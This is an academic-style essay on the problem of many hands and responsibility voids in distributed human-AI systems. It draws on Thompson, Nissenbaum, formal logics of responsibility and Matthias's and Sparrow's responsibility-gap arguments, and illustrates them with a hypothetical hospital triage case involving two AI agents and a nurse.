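# The Problem of Many Hands in Distributed Human-AI Systems

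## The problem of many hands and the parties in an AI system

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people or organisations contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, in an article about government officials. Other writers have since applied the idea to companies, software and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In typical cases, such as oil spills and bank failures, many people's actions mattered to the result, but no single person did anything on the scale of the damage.

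AI systems are prone to the problem of many hands because a single organisation seldom builds and runs an entire system. A laboratory trains a model, another company builds a product on it, and a third organisation uses the product. Some of these products are now AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using software tools and may call on agents that other companies run. Several recent authors hold that this division of work makes the whole system less safe, but it might also make it safer, since each added party could notice a mistake.

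### A hospital, two agents and a nurse

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. An AI laboratory trained a language model, and a software firm built the agent on it. Both are developers: the laboratory developed the model, and the firm developed the product. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

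A woman arrives with chest pain. The triage agent processes her records, ranks her as urgent and drafts an order for a blood thinner. To set the dose, it queries a pharmacy agent, which another company built and runs. The query leaves out her kidney disease, which appears deep in her records and makes her body clear the drug more slowly. The pharmacy agent returns the standard dose. A nurse with a dozen such drafts waiting on his screen approves the order, and the woman bleeds badly.

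Each party has a defense, and all of these defenses could be true at once. The laboratory never sold a medical product. The firm requires a human to approve each order, and a human approved this one. The hospital bought a tool that the firm had vouched for. The pharmacy company's agent correctly answered the question it received, and the nurse had only a few seconds.

### The two answers Thompson rejected

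*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) concerns moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) complained that writers on public ethics tended to imagine a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. Real governments do not work that way, and Thompson thought the two usual ways of dealing with this both distorted the idea of responsibility.

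One approach is hierarchical and blames whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. This always identifies someone. But superiors control their subordinates imperfectly, an objection that appears in Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 article. Thompson (2014) also observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. If the hospital's chief executive takes responsibility, nobody has to find out why the query left out the kidneys. Unlike the parts of a single government department, the laboratory, the two companies and the hospital also have no common superior to blame.

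The other answer is to blame the group, either by holding every member equally responsible or by holding the organisation itself responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can bear blame at all, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the main positions. Peter French distinguished loose collections of people, such as a crowd at a road accident, from organisations with their own decision procedures. He argued that such an organisation can act intentionally and bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members. John Ladd, by contrast, argued that organisations only calculate how to reach their goals, much as a machine does, and that moral rules serve only as limits on the calculation.

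Thompson did not think this dispute mattered much. One can fine an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, and if it is one, its members still bear the consequences. He objected to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then all the members are equally to blame or all of them go free (Thompson, 2017, *Designing Responsibility*). An official who fought a bad decision is treated the same as the one who pushed it through. In the hospital case, the hospital is an organisation in French's sense, but the supply chain that connects it to the laboratory and the two companies has no procedure for making decisions as a body. On French's own account, the chain may therefore not be a group agent that can be blamed.

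### Two criteria, and the excuses that go with them

Thompson's alternative was to keep assigning responsibility to individuals, but with better criteria. He held that people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion sets only a threshold. Ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so they determine how much responsibility a person has once that threshold is met.

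A person ordinarily counts as a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without that person's act. Many people can meet this test, so meeting it does not make someone the most important cause. Thompson noted that to single somebody out, we also have to ask what we expect of someone in that position. For example, an oil executive who neglected his duties may deserve mention ahead of the workers on the rig, even if their actions contributed more to the disaster.

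The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" challenges the causal criterion. In an organisation it is often true, because people in the same job are interchangeable. Thompson replies that everyone who would have done the same could use this excuse, which would leave nobody responsible. He therefore amended the test, borrowing from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. Suppose a second nurse was ready to approve the same draft. On the ordinary test, the first nurse did not cause the bleed, since the order would have gone through anyway. On the amended test, his approval was a cause, because without the second nurse the order could not have gone through unless he approved it.

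A related excuse is "It's not my job." According to Wikisum, Thompson accepted it where the office is really far from the chain of events, but he did not excuse advisers just because someone else made the final decision. The software firm's position is similar to an adviser's, since its agent writes a draft and the nurse makes the decision. How far that excuses the firm depends on how much the draft influences the nurse's decision.

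People contest the other criterion by pleading that they did not know or had no choice. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and his standard for negligence is one that an organisation can be expected to meet. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still negligent if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The firm could have known that an agent which condenses long records will sometimes drop a detail that matters, even though it could not have foreseen the specific case of this woman's kidneys.

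Officials who plead compulsion usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. Thompson compared them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having few options does not cancel responsibility, but we must establish which options were realistic. If the nurse could not have held the draft back for ten minutes, he carries less of the blame, and the next question is who gave him a dozen drafts at once.

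Thompson also advised describing the outcome narrowly. No individual caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill", but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. I think this is the most useful part of his method for AI systems, since describing a failure as "the query omitted the kidney disease" rather than "the agent harmed a patient" narrows the search to a few people who could explain the omission.

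Thompson conceded that all the blame one can fairly assign to individuals still falls short of accounting for a disaster on the scale of the financial crisis. This gap later led him to propose named overseers for the design of organisations. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, denies that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among people. On his view, if several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, each is fully responsible, however many others helped. If Zimmerman is right, dividing work among many people does not reduce anyone's responsibility, though it can still make it harder to tell who is responsible.

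### Blame, answering and paying

Moral responsibility is easy to confuse with accountability and liability. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who described a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or an oversight committee, that may question the actor, pass judgement and sometimes punish. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to suffer a penalty for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* remarks that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. The use of "accountability" is even less consistent. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental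 organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it.

In the hospital, the three can fall on different parties. A court might make the software firm pay under strict liability, a rule that requires no proof of fault, even if nobody at the firm did anything blameworthy. A regulator might summon the hospital's director to explain an order she never saw. The nurse might deserve some blame but face no proceedings.

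In their survey, Cranefield and Oren draw on the public administration literature to give two reasons why accountability matters to safety. People who expect to answer for a task put more effort into it, and their explanations teach others what works. But Cranefield and Oren also note that people who expect scrutiny can become wary of change and of taking risks.

Scholars disagree about how closely the three should match. Thompson wanted accountability to follow responsibility, because sanctions are less likely to change conduct that people cannot reasonably regard as their own. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, especially where many hands make blame hard to assign. If that works, a firm may take care even when no one can show that it was at fault.

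### From computers to machine learning

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She feared that as computers took over tasks from people, harms would occur that nobody took responsibility for, and she identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined each barrier for machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from statistical training on data.

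The problem of many hands was one barrier, and Nissenbaum found it at several levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate groups write its parts, and the program depends on other programs and on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning involves still more people, since different people may choose the data, define the task, train the model, select the version that scores best or monitor it in use. Many teams also start from a model that a large company has already trained, which is also the work of many people. The hospital's triage agent has this structure.

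Another barrier was that programmers described "bugs" as a natural hazard of software, implying that nobody could have avoided them and so nobody was at fault. In 1996 this could be just an excuse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it has become more plausible, because a statistical model makes some errors however well its developers build it. They imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developers can say that they always expected some misses.

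People also use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming the machine and no longer looking for the humans behind it. The tumour detector's developers can deflect blame in a newer way. As long as its overall error rate stays within the promised bound, they can say that it performed as specified, even though people chose that bound. They can also blame random steps in training, since changing only the order of the training examples can change which tumours a model misses.

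Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products but used licence terms to disclaim liability for the damage those products caused. Companies now also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Some blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

These barriers also arise in older software that doesn't use AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies all four to a computer-controlled radiation machine whose failures led the US Food and Drug Administration to restructure its reporting requirements for such equipment. Cooper and colleagues do not regard the barriers as permanent. They call tracing a harm through reused models an "addressable technical challenge", and they point to unfair discrimination, which researchers set out to reduce when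 they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of the data.

### The claim about networks of agents

The argument that divided responsibility makes AI systems less safe is a chain:

1. When many parties contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to see who is responsible for it.
2. Parties that expect no blame take less care, meaning costly effort that lowers the chance or size of a harm.
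3. Nobody finds out where a failure began, or the news never reaches a party able to fix it, so the fault remains.
4. With less care and fewer corrections, the system drifts away from what the people it serves and affects would want on reflection. It becomes less aligned, in the usual term.

Thompson made most of these points about governments in 2014. He wrote that when many hands are involved, individuals are less likely to see their own responsibility and others are less likely to hold them to it. He also wrote that incentives weaken, and that if no one is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about the problem. His cases were the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis. They illustrate the argument, but he did not compare organisations with many hands to organisations with few, so the cases cannot show that many hands made failure more likely.

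Several papers on AI agents examine how responsibility is divided among many parties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on the assumption that the humans involved have clearly separate roles, and that agents make this assumption less reliable. They also argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not fix fragmented responsibility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) attributes the problem to agents that trigger one another's behaviour, which spreads responsibility across owners, users and designers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds a many-hands problem wherever several agents interact to produce a collective action. *No One to Blame* (2026) also points to supply chains between companies and to deliberate efforts to shift blame onto other firms, end users or the AI system itself.

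Some papers go further. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers an impossibility theorem for groups of humans and agents, but the theorem relies on the demanding requirement that responsibility be fully allocated for every type of outcome. Thompson had already doubted that human organisations could meet this requirement. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contends that human organisations at least have a chain of command that settles who is ultimately responsible, while networks of agents have none. It argues that an agent that coordinates others can see little of their reasoning, and that the others lack the wider context. This description of the agents is plausible, but the contrast with humans is weaker because it depends on the hierarchical answer that Thompson rejected.

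*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) accepts that no single agent may be fully responsible for a collective result but considers the problem tractable. Corporate law already holds a firm liable as one legal entity, without first dividing the fault among its employees, and the paper proposes similar structures for groups of agents. Someone would have to create such a structure for the hospital's two agents, because they belong to different companies and no single legal entity covers both.

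Even if the first link in the chain holds, the rest does not necessarily follow. A firm that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a customer may take care whether or not anyone could fairly blame it, and an engineer can repair a fault without knowing who was to blame. The number of hands is also a poor guide. Thompson admitted that his own remedy creates more of them, with more precisely defined responsibilities. The hospital did much the same when it put a nurse between the agent's draft and the patient. Whether that made the patient safer depends on what the nurse could see and how long he had to look.

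## How a shared outcome can leave nobody responsible

In their 2015 book on the subject, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands as a case in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. This differs from a case in which one of the many contributors to a harm is to blame but is hard to find. Philosophers speak of a responsibility void when several parties produce an outcome and none of them individually meets the conditions of responsibility for it.

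### How a void arises

Philosophers commonly add two conditions to Thompson's causation, knowledge and freedom from compulsion. The person must have been capable of moral choice and must have done something wrong. A void arises when every contributor fails at least one of these conditions, even if they fail different ones. The hospital case may be an example, if the laboratory did nothing wrong, the pharmacy company could not have known and the nurse had no real choice.

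TU Delft's course page *The Problem of Many Hands* gives an example in which nobody is individually responsible, mainly because nobody knew of the danger. A fire brigade buys suits made of a promising new material, which turns out to cause cancer on contact with washing powder, and an employee dies. Four people play a part, including the director who hired the designer and the worker who cleaned the suits. The case also fits van de Poel's definition if these people could together have arranged to test the material with detergent, because the group then failed to do something within its power. If nobody could have known of the danger, the death was an accident.

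The definition therefore needs a group that we can hold responsible, and the hospital's supply chain may not be a group agent in French's sense. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of the 2015 book, describes a looser kind of group, the "occasional collection". Its members have no common aim, but we can reasonably expect them to organise to avoid a harm. This description plausibly covers the hospital and the two companies, which could have agreed on what a dosing query must contain. Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), who took climate change as their example, held that a gap in the distribution of responsibility is a problem only if it is morally problematic, which leaves out accidents that nobody should have prevented.

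### One condition in place of five

Logicians and computer scientists who study voids usually replace this list with a single condition. It comes from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969, that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take "could have done otherwise" to mean having an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. On this definition, a party is responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and the party had such an action. The formal papers thus use as a full definition what Frankfurt stated only as a necessary condition, in a principle he was arguing against.

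Their opening example is a road accident. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind him was too heavy to stop and hit his car. The uncle could have guaranteed no collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could do nothing at that moment to guarantee it. Under the definition, the uncle is therefore responsible for the crash and the lorry driver is not, although the uncle was trying to obey the law. The definition is based on the power to prevent an outcome and leaves out what anyone could reasonably expect of the people involved.

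The verdict also depends on where the model starts. If it included the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, he too would have had a way to prevent the crash. Braham and van Hees (2009) make this point about formal models in general in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. If a neighbour promises to water a plant and forgets, the Queen of England also failed to water it, and she avoids counting as a cause only because the modeller left her out. They conclude that no way of choosing whom to include is morally neutral.

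### Shared blame and voids in two tables

Suppose the software firm can make its triage agent refuse to draft a blood-thinner order without a kidney test, and the hospital can require a pharmacist to check every such order. Either safeguard would stop the overdose, so it can happen only if neither party uses its safeguard.

| | Hospital keeps its safeguard | Hospital drops its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
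| Firm keeps its safeguard | No harm | No harm |
| Firm drops its safeguard | No harm | Harm: both are responsible |

If both parties drop their safeguards, each could have prevented the harm to the patient, whatever the other did. This is shared blame, which the formal papers call "diffusion of responsibility", though psychologists use that term for the tendency of people in groups to do less. Jiang and Naumov regard shared blame as undesirable because each party can point at the other in a "circle of blame". But nobody escapes responsibility in this table.

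Now suppose that the fault is already in the product. The firm can ship a repair, which works only if the hospital installs it.

| | Hospital installs what it receives | Hospital does not install |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ships the repair | No harm | Harm: nobody is responsible |
| Firm does not ship | Harm: nobody is responsible | Harm: nobody is responsible |

We assume for now that the firm and the hospital decide independently. Shipping does not guarantee safety, because the hospital might not install, and a policy of installing does not guarantee it either, because the firm might ship nothing. Neither party had an action that would have guaranteed safety whatever the other did, so every harm in the table is a void. Both tables involve two parties, but they differ in whether one careful party is enough to prevent harm.

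### When the order of moves removes a void

In practice the firm moves first and the hospital knows whether a repair has arrived. This changes the result only when the firm ships the repair and the hospital does not install it. The hospital is then responsible, because installing the repair would certainly have prevented the harm. If the firm does not ship, there is still nobody responsible, because the hospital has nothing to install and the firm can still say that shipping would not have guaranteed that the harm was prevented.

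Jiang and Naumov describe the same structure in decisions about the death penalty. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. The board decides first, and a refusal ends the matter. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused. Nobody is responsible for the execution, although the board's refusal was enough to bring it about. The same problem would arise with the roles reversed if the governor decided first.

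Making decisions in a set order works better for coordination problems. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, must present a man and a woman in matching costumes. If they choose their colours independently and all three differ, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, either man could have matched her, so both share the blame for a failure. If the men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. Ordering removes the responsibility void here because someone who chooses later can produce a match whatever the earlier choices were, whereas in the clemency case no later decision can make up for an early refusal.

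Having agents act in a set order cannot remove shared blame that would exist without that order, because an action that works whatever the others do still works once some of their choices are known.

For the repair, reversing the order of the decisions only moves the void. Suppose the hospital first decides whether to accept automatic updates. If it accepts them and the firm ships nothing, the firm is responsible, but if the hospital declines them, nobody is. The void disappears only if the contract gives the hospital no choice, because the firm then decides alone.

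### Freedom from voids and the power to decide

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved that this connection between voids and power holds generally for decisions with two possible outcomes, Yes and No, in which everyone can see the earlier moves. They call a procedure an elected dictatorship if, however events unfold, at some point a single party could guarantee a Yes or a No, whichever it chose. Different parties may hold this power on different paths. A procedure is free of voids if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

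Someone who could have guaranteed either answer could have prevented whichever one came about, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that on some path nobody ever holds both guarantees. If nobody on that path can ever guarantee either answer, its outcome is already a void. Otherwise, take the first moment at which some party can guarantee an answer, say No. That party can't also guarantee a Yes, and nobody else can at that moment, because two parties with opposite guarantees might both act on them. Events can then continue to a No without anyone gaining the power to guarantee a Yes. Nobody had that power earlier either, so that No is a void.

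Naumov and Tao illustrate the idea with a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No member can guarantee either answer, so none is ever responsible. The dean could have settled the matter at the start, so she is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Holding her responsible removes the void, but it resembles the hierarchical answer Thompson rejected. A dean may delegate because the committee knows more than she does, but that reason makes no difference under the formal definition.

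The theorem also requires a responsible party for both good and bad outcomes, which is more than anyone concerned with safety needs. In the table with two safeguards, neither party can force a harm, so there is no dictator, but both parties are responsible for every harm. Naumov and Tao's example of launching US nuclear missiles has a similar form. A launch needs an order from the president and two officers turning keys together. All three people are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao see the lack of a responsible party as a problem when the country is under attack and fails to respond, but someone who worries only about wrongful launches can accept it.

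*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves a theorem about shared blame that parallels the one about *voids*. When parties move one after another, a procedure can rule out shared blame only if it is an elected dictatorship or, with two parties, an outright dictatorship. A majority vote by paper ballot also rules out shared blame, without a dictator, but none of its voters can guarantee an outcome alone, just as no member of the dean's committee could.

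Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reached a related result with a weaker definition of responsibility and at least three possible outcomes. They added the idea of fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee's vote is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair picks Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, Charlie in another. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation must have a dictator, someone able to force any outcome.

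They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, which let culpable managers escape responsibility, or a dictator, who loses the knowledge that other participants bring. Under fragmentation, people who want to avoid blame can dispute how much each feature matters, but in a supply chain this seems acceptable. The firm would answer for the missing kidney disease and the hospital for the dozen drafts on the nurse's screen. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly would produce roughly the same result.

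This changes when people cannot see what others have done. Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob could have changed the result by drawing the other straw, but he did not know which was which, so it would be odd to blame him. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible party *knew how* to prevent the outcome. The equivalence then no longer holds, and the procedures free of voids fall between a stricter and a looser version of elected dictatorship. The nurse is in Bob's position. Rejecting the draft would have prevented the bleed, but rejecting a correct draft could leave another patient with an untreated clot, and a correct draft would have looked the same. He had a reliable way to prevent harm only if he had time to open the record.

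Naumov and Tao also point out that their equivalence fails once there is a third possible outcome. One party may then be able to block each outcome without being able to guarantee any.

### Checking a large system for voids

With two parties, one can check for a responsibility void by listing every combination of their actions in a table. If each of n parties chooses between two actions, the table has 2ⁿ cells, so thirty parties produce more than a billion, even if the rule for when harm occurs fits on one line. Jiang and Naumov asked whether one could detect a void from the rule without building the table. They considered only the simple case in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, and found that even there no efficient method works for every rule, assuming standard conjectures about computation.

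Showing that a system has no voids is difficult because, for *every* combination of choices that ends in harm, one has to show that *some* party had an action that would have prevented the harm *however* the others later replied. A completed sudoku can be checked quickly, but here, even after someone names the party and the action, one must still search through all the possible replies, and then repeat this for every harmful combination.

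Computer scientists call a problem with these three layers Π₃-complete. Ruling out shared blame has two layers and is Π₂-complete. Oddly, ruling out both voids and shared blame is also Π₂-complete, so the combined question belongs to an easier class than the question about voids alone.

These are worst-case results. A supply chain of a dozen companies with two choices each has 4,096 combinations, which a laptop can check in moments. The results matter more for networks of hundreds of agents, though even a network that large may have a simple structure that makes the check easy.

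### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern replaced the yes-or-no verdict on responsibility with a number. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that party decisive. The degree is 1 for a party that is already decisive (k = 0) and 0 for a party that no set of changes would make decisive.

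Suppose a committee passes a motion by 11 votes to 0. No single voter was decisive. If five had voted against the motion, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, each member of the majority would have had a degree of 1.

In the repair table, if the firm ships nothing and the hospital would not have installed the repair anyway, either party would become decisive if the other changed its choice. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whereas neither was responsible under the counterfactual definition. If the firm ships and the hospital does not install, the hospital has a degree of 1.

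The measure also shows why the number of contributors does not by itself determine how responsible each one is. Suppose ten parties each had a safeguard that would have prevented a failure on its own, and all ten dropped theirs. Each party was decisive, so each has a degree of 1. Suppose instead that a repair needed all ten parties and all ten neglected it. Nine others would have had to act before any one party could make the difference, so each has a degree of 1/10. Adding steps that must all succeed therefore dilutes responsibility for a failure, while adding redundant safeguards does not.

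These numbers can add up to more than one, as they do for eleven voters with 1/6 each. Zimmerman could accept this, since he denied that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide. The numbers measure how close a party came to making the difference, regardless of what it knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a separate degree of blame, which averages these numbers over the situations that the party thought possible.

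### Whether the condition is too strict

Few parties in a large system can guarantee anything. If responsibility requires a guarantee, responsibility voids will be common, but this could be a fault in the definition. The clemency board refused clemency to an innocent man, and its refusal was sufficient for his death. Most people would say the board bears some responsibility, even though the governor might also have refused.

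Braham and van Hees offered a weaker condition in 2009. Under it, a person is responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, their action was a causal factor in the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a causal factor. They count an action as a causal factor if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was actually present and was sufficient for the outcome. This is the later form of the test that Thompson borrowed from Hart and Honoré. If three walkers rescue someone by lifting a tree trunk that two could have lifted, each helped to cause the rescue.

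A person meets the third requirement if they could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if they could not have prevented it. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who fire at the same victim. The second would have fired anyway, so the first could not have saved the victim by holding back. The first is still responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the killers. The same reasoning removes most of the responsibility void in the repair table. A firm that ships nothing has done something sufficient for the harm, and it could have avoided being a cause by shipping. The board is responsible for the execution for the same reason.

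On this account, even the overuse of a common pasture has responsible parties. No herder can save the pasture alone, but each herder whose grazing helped cause the overuse is responsible if they could reasonably have grazed fewer cattle. A family that would starve without its cattle therefore has an excuse, as does a driver who surrenders his car at gunpoint to a man who then uses it in a robbery. Braham and van Hees do not say which alternatives are reasonable, and much of the moral disagreement is then about that question.

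The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a case in which a group makes a decision that every member opposes. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. Under their rules, they buy the device if a majority agrees on each of three points: that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different point, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet every point passes by two votes to one, so they buy the device. A review panel that votes separately on an AI model's tests, security and monitoring could likewise release the model against every member's judgement.

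Pettit concluded that the group was responsible and none of its members was. Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted No on every point, so all three are responsible if voting against one's own beliefs is acceptable. It may not be acceptable for experts whose job is to give honest judgements, and in that case there is a responsibility void, as Pettit concluded. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) later showed more generally which procedures of this kind rule out voids. Those with a monotonic rule do, which roughly means that more support on one point can never count against the final decision.

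Some voids remain under the weaker condition. If two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different cafés, neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Voids also remain when everyone acts on a false but justified belief. Braham and van Hees at first thought such cases too peculiar to worry about, but in 2018 they conceded that this was unconvincing outside committees. Justified false beliefs seem quite ordinary in supply chains. The pharmacy company, for example, may have had good reason to believe that a query would mention any disease that affects the dose.

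### Responsibility for the void itself

Another reply is to keep the strict condition and apply it a second time. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who could have prevented the void. In the repair case, a firm that ships nothing could have prevented it by shipping the repair. If the hospital had then failed to install the repair, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm. The firm is therefore second-order responsible, meaning that it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm. The clemency board is in the same position.

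Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to no one, nobody is responsible for the missing review, and the chair is responsible for that void. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, nobody is responsible for the void either. This is a second-order void, and one must ask who could have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov proved that this regress ends if n parties each act once, in a fixed order and with knowledge of all earlier moves. For every harm in that setting, at least one party is responsible at order n or lower.

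The usual alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. When the firm ships nothing, that group is the firm and the hospital, so blame is shared again. Higher-order responsibility picks out the firm alone, but each added order makes it harder to compute and harder to recognise as blame. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every void is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each order adds two layers to the search. Calling the first of ten parties tenth-order responsible means little more than that it could have passed the problem on in better condition.

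The theorem also depends on everyone knowing the earlier moves. The nurse did not know what the query had left out, so the hospital case does not meet that requirement.

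## Whether machines that learn create a further responsibility gap

In the voids described so far, somebody usually lacked information that another person had. The pharmacy company did not know about the woman's kidney disease, although it was in her records. A responsibility gap is a void that supposedly arises because no human could foresee or control what a learning machine did. If such gaps exist, they could arise even when a single careful person made the machine, and better communication would not close them.

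### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people ordinarily hold whoever had control of a machine responsible for what happens. The operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves as the manual or common knowledge says it will, and the maker is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

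Matthias argued that this arrangement breaks down for learning machines:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of those facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it later does.
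3. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias largely assumed the third step and spent most of the paper on the second. The programmer of an ordinary program writes all the instructions and can find a mistake by reading them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people can only test it and observe the results. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error. If it keeps learning while in use, its designer has to permit some errors, because it learns from them.

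In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the shortest possible waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait.

Human supervision is not always available as a remedy. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society will not give up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control are too complex for programs simple enough to verify.

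Many current AI systems fit the argument only loosely. A laboratory typically fixes a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model does not keep learning from its users as the lift does. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of what people might type. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, puts the number of possible full-length prompts for the now-obsolete GPT-4 at about 10^640,000. The second step of the argument can therefore hold even when a system does not learn in use, though what people cannot predict is then which input will cause a failure.

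Matthias set aside two points in footnotes, and much of the later disagreement is about whether he was right to do so. He granted that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it did not advertise their dangers, but he called this "a different point". He also denied that statistics help settle who is responsible for an error, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors.

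### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued for a similar gap by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever used it accepted that risk. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less its decisions are the programmers' own. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose its targets. Sparrow also ruled out the weapon itself, because he held that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, which requires that it can suffer.

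*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, a survey of 3,315 US residents, found that people wanted to punish automated systems for harm even though they doubted that punishment would deter anything or give the machine what it deserved. People's desire to punish a machine does not establish that it is a fitting target of blame.

Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths.

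He rules out each candidate separately, so at most he shows that no *individual* is responsible. The programmers, the officer and the government that bought the weapon might have been able to prevent the attack together. That would make the case a problem of many hands, which armies faced long before they had autonomous weapons.

### Four gaps

Both arguments concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this focus is too narrow and distinguish four kinds of responsibility that may be missing. One of them, "culpability", is close to what the previous sections called moral responsibility for a harm.

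| Gap | What is missing | An example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Every party has a valid excuse |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their decisions to each other | The nurse cannot tell the patient why the draft contained that dose |
| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot explain how a private firm's software ranks patients |
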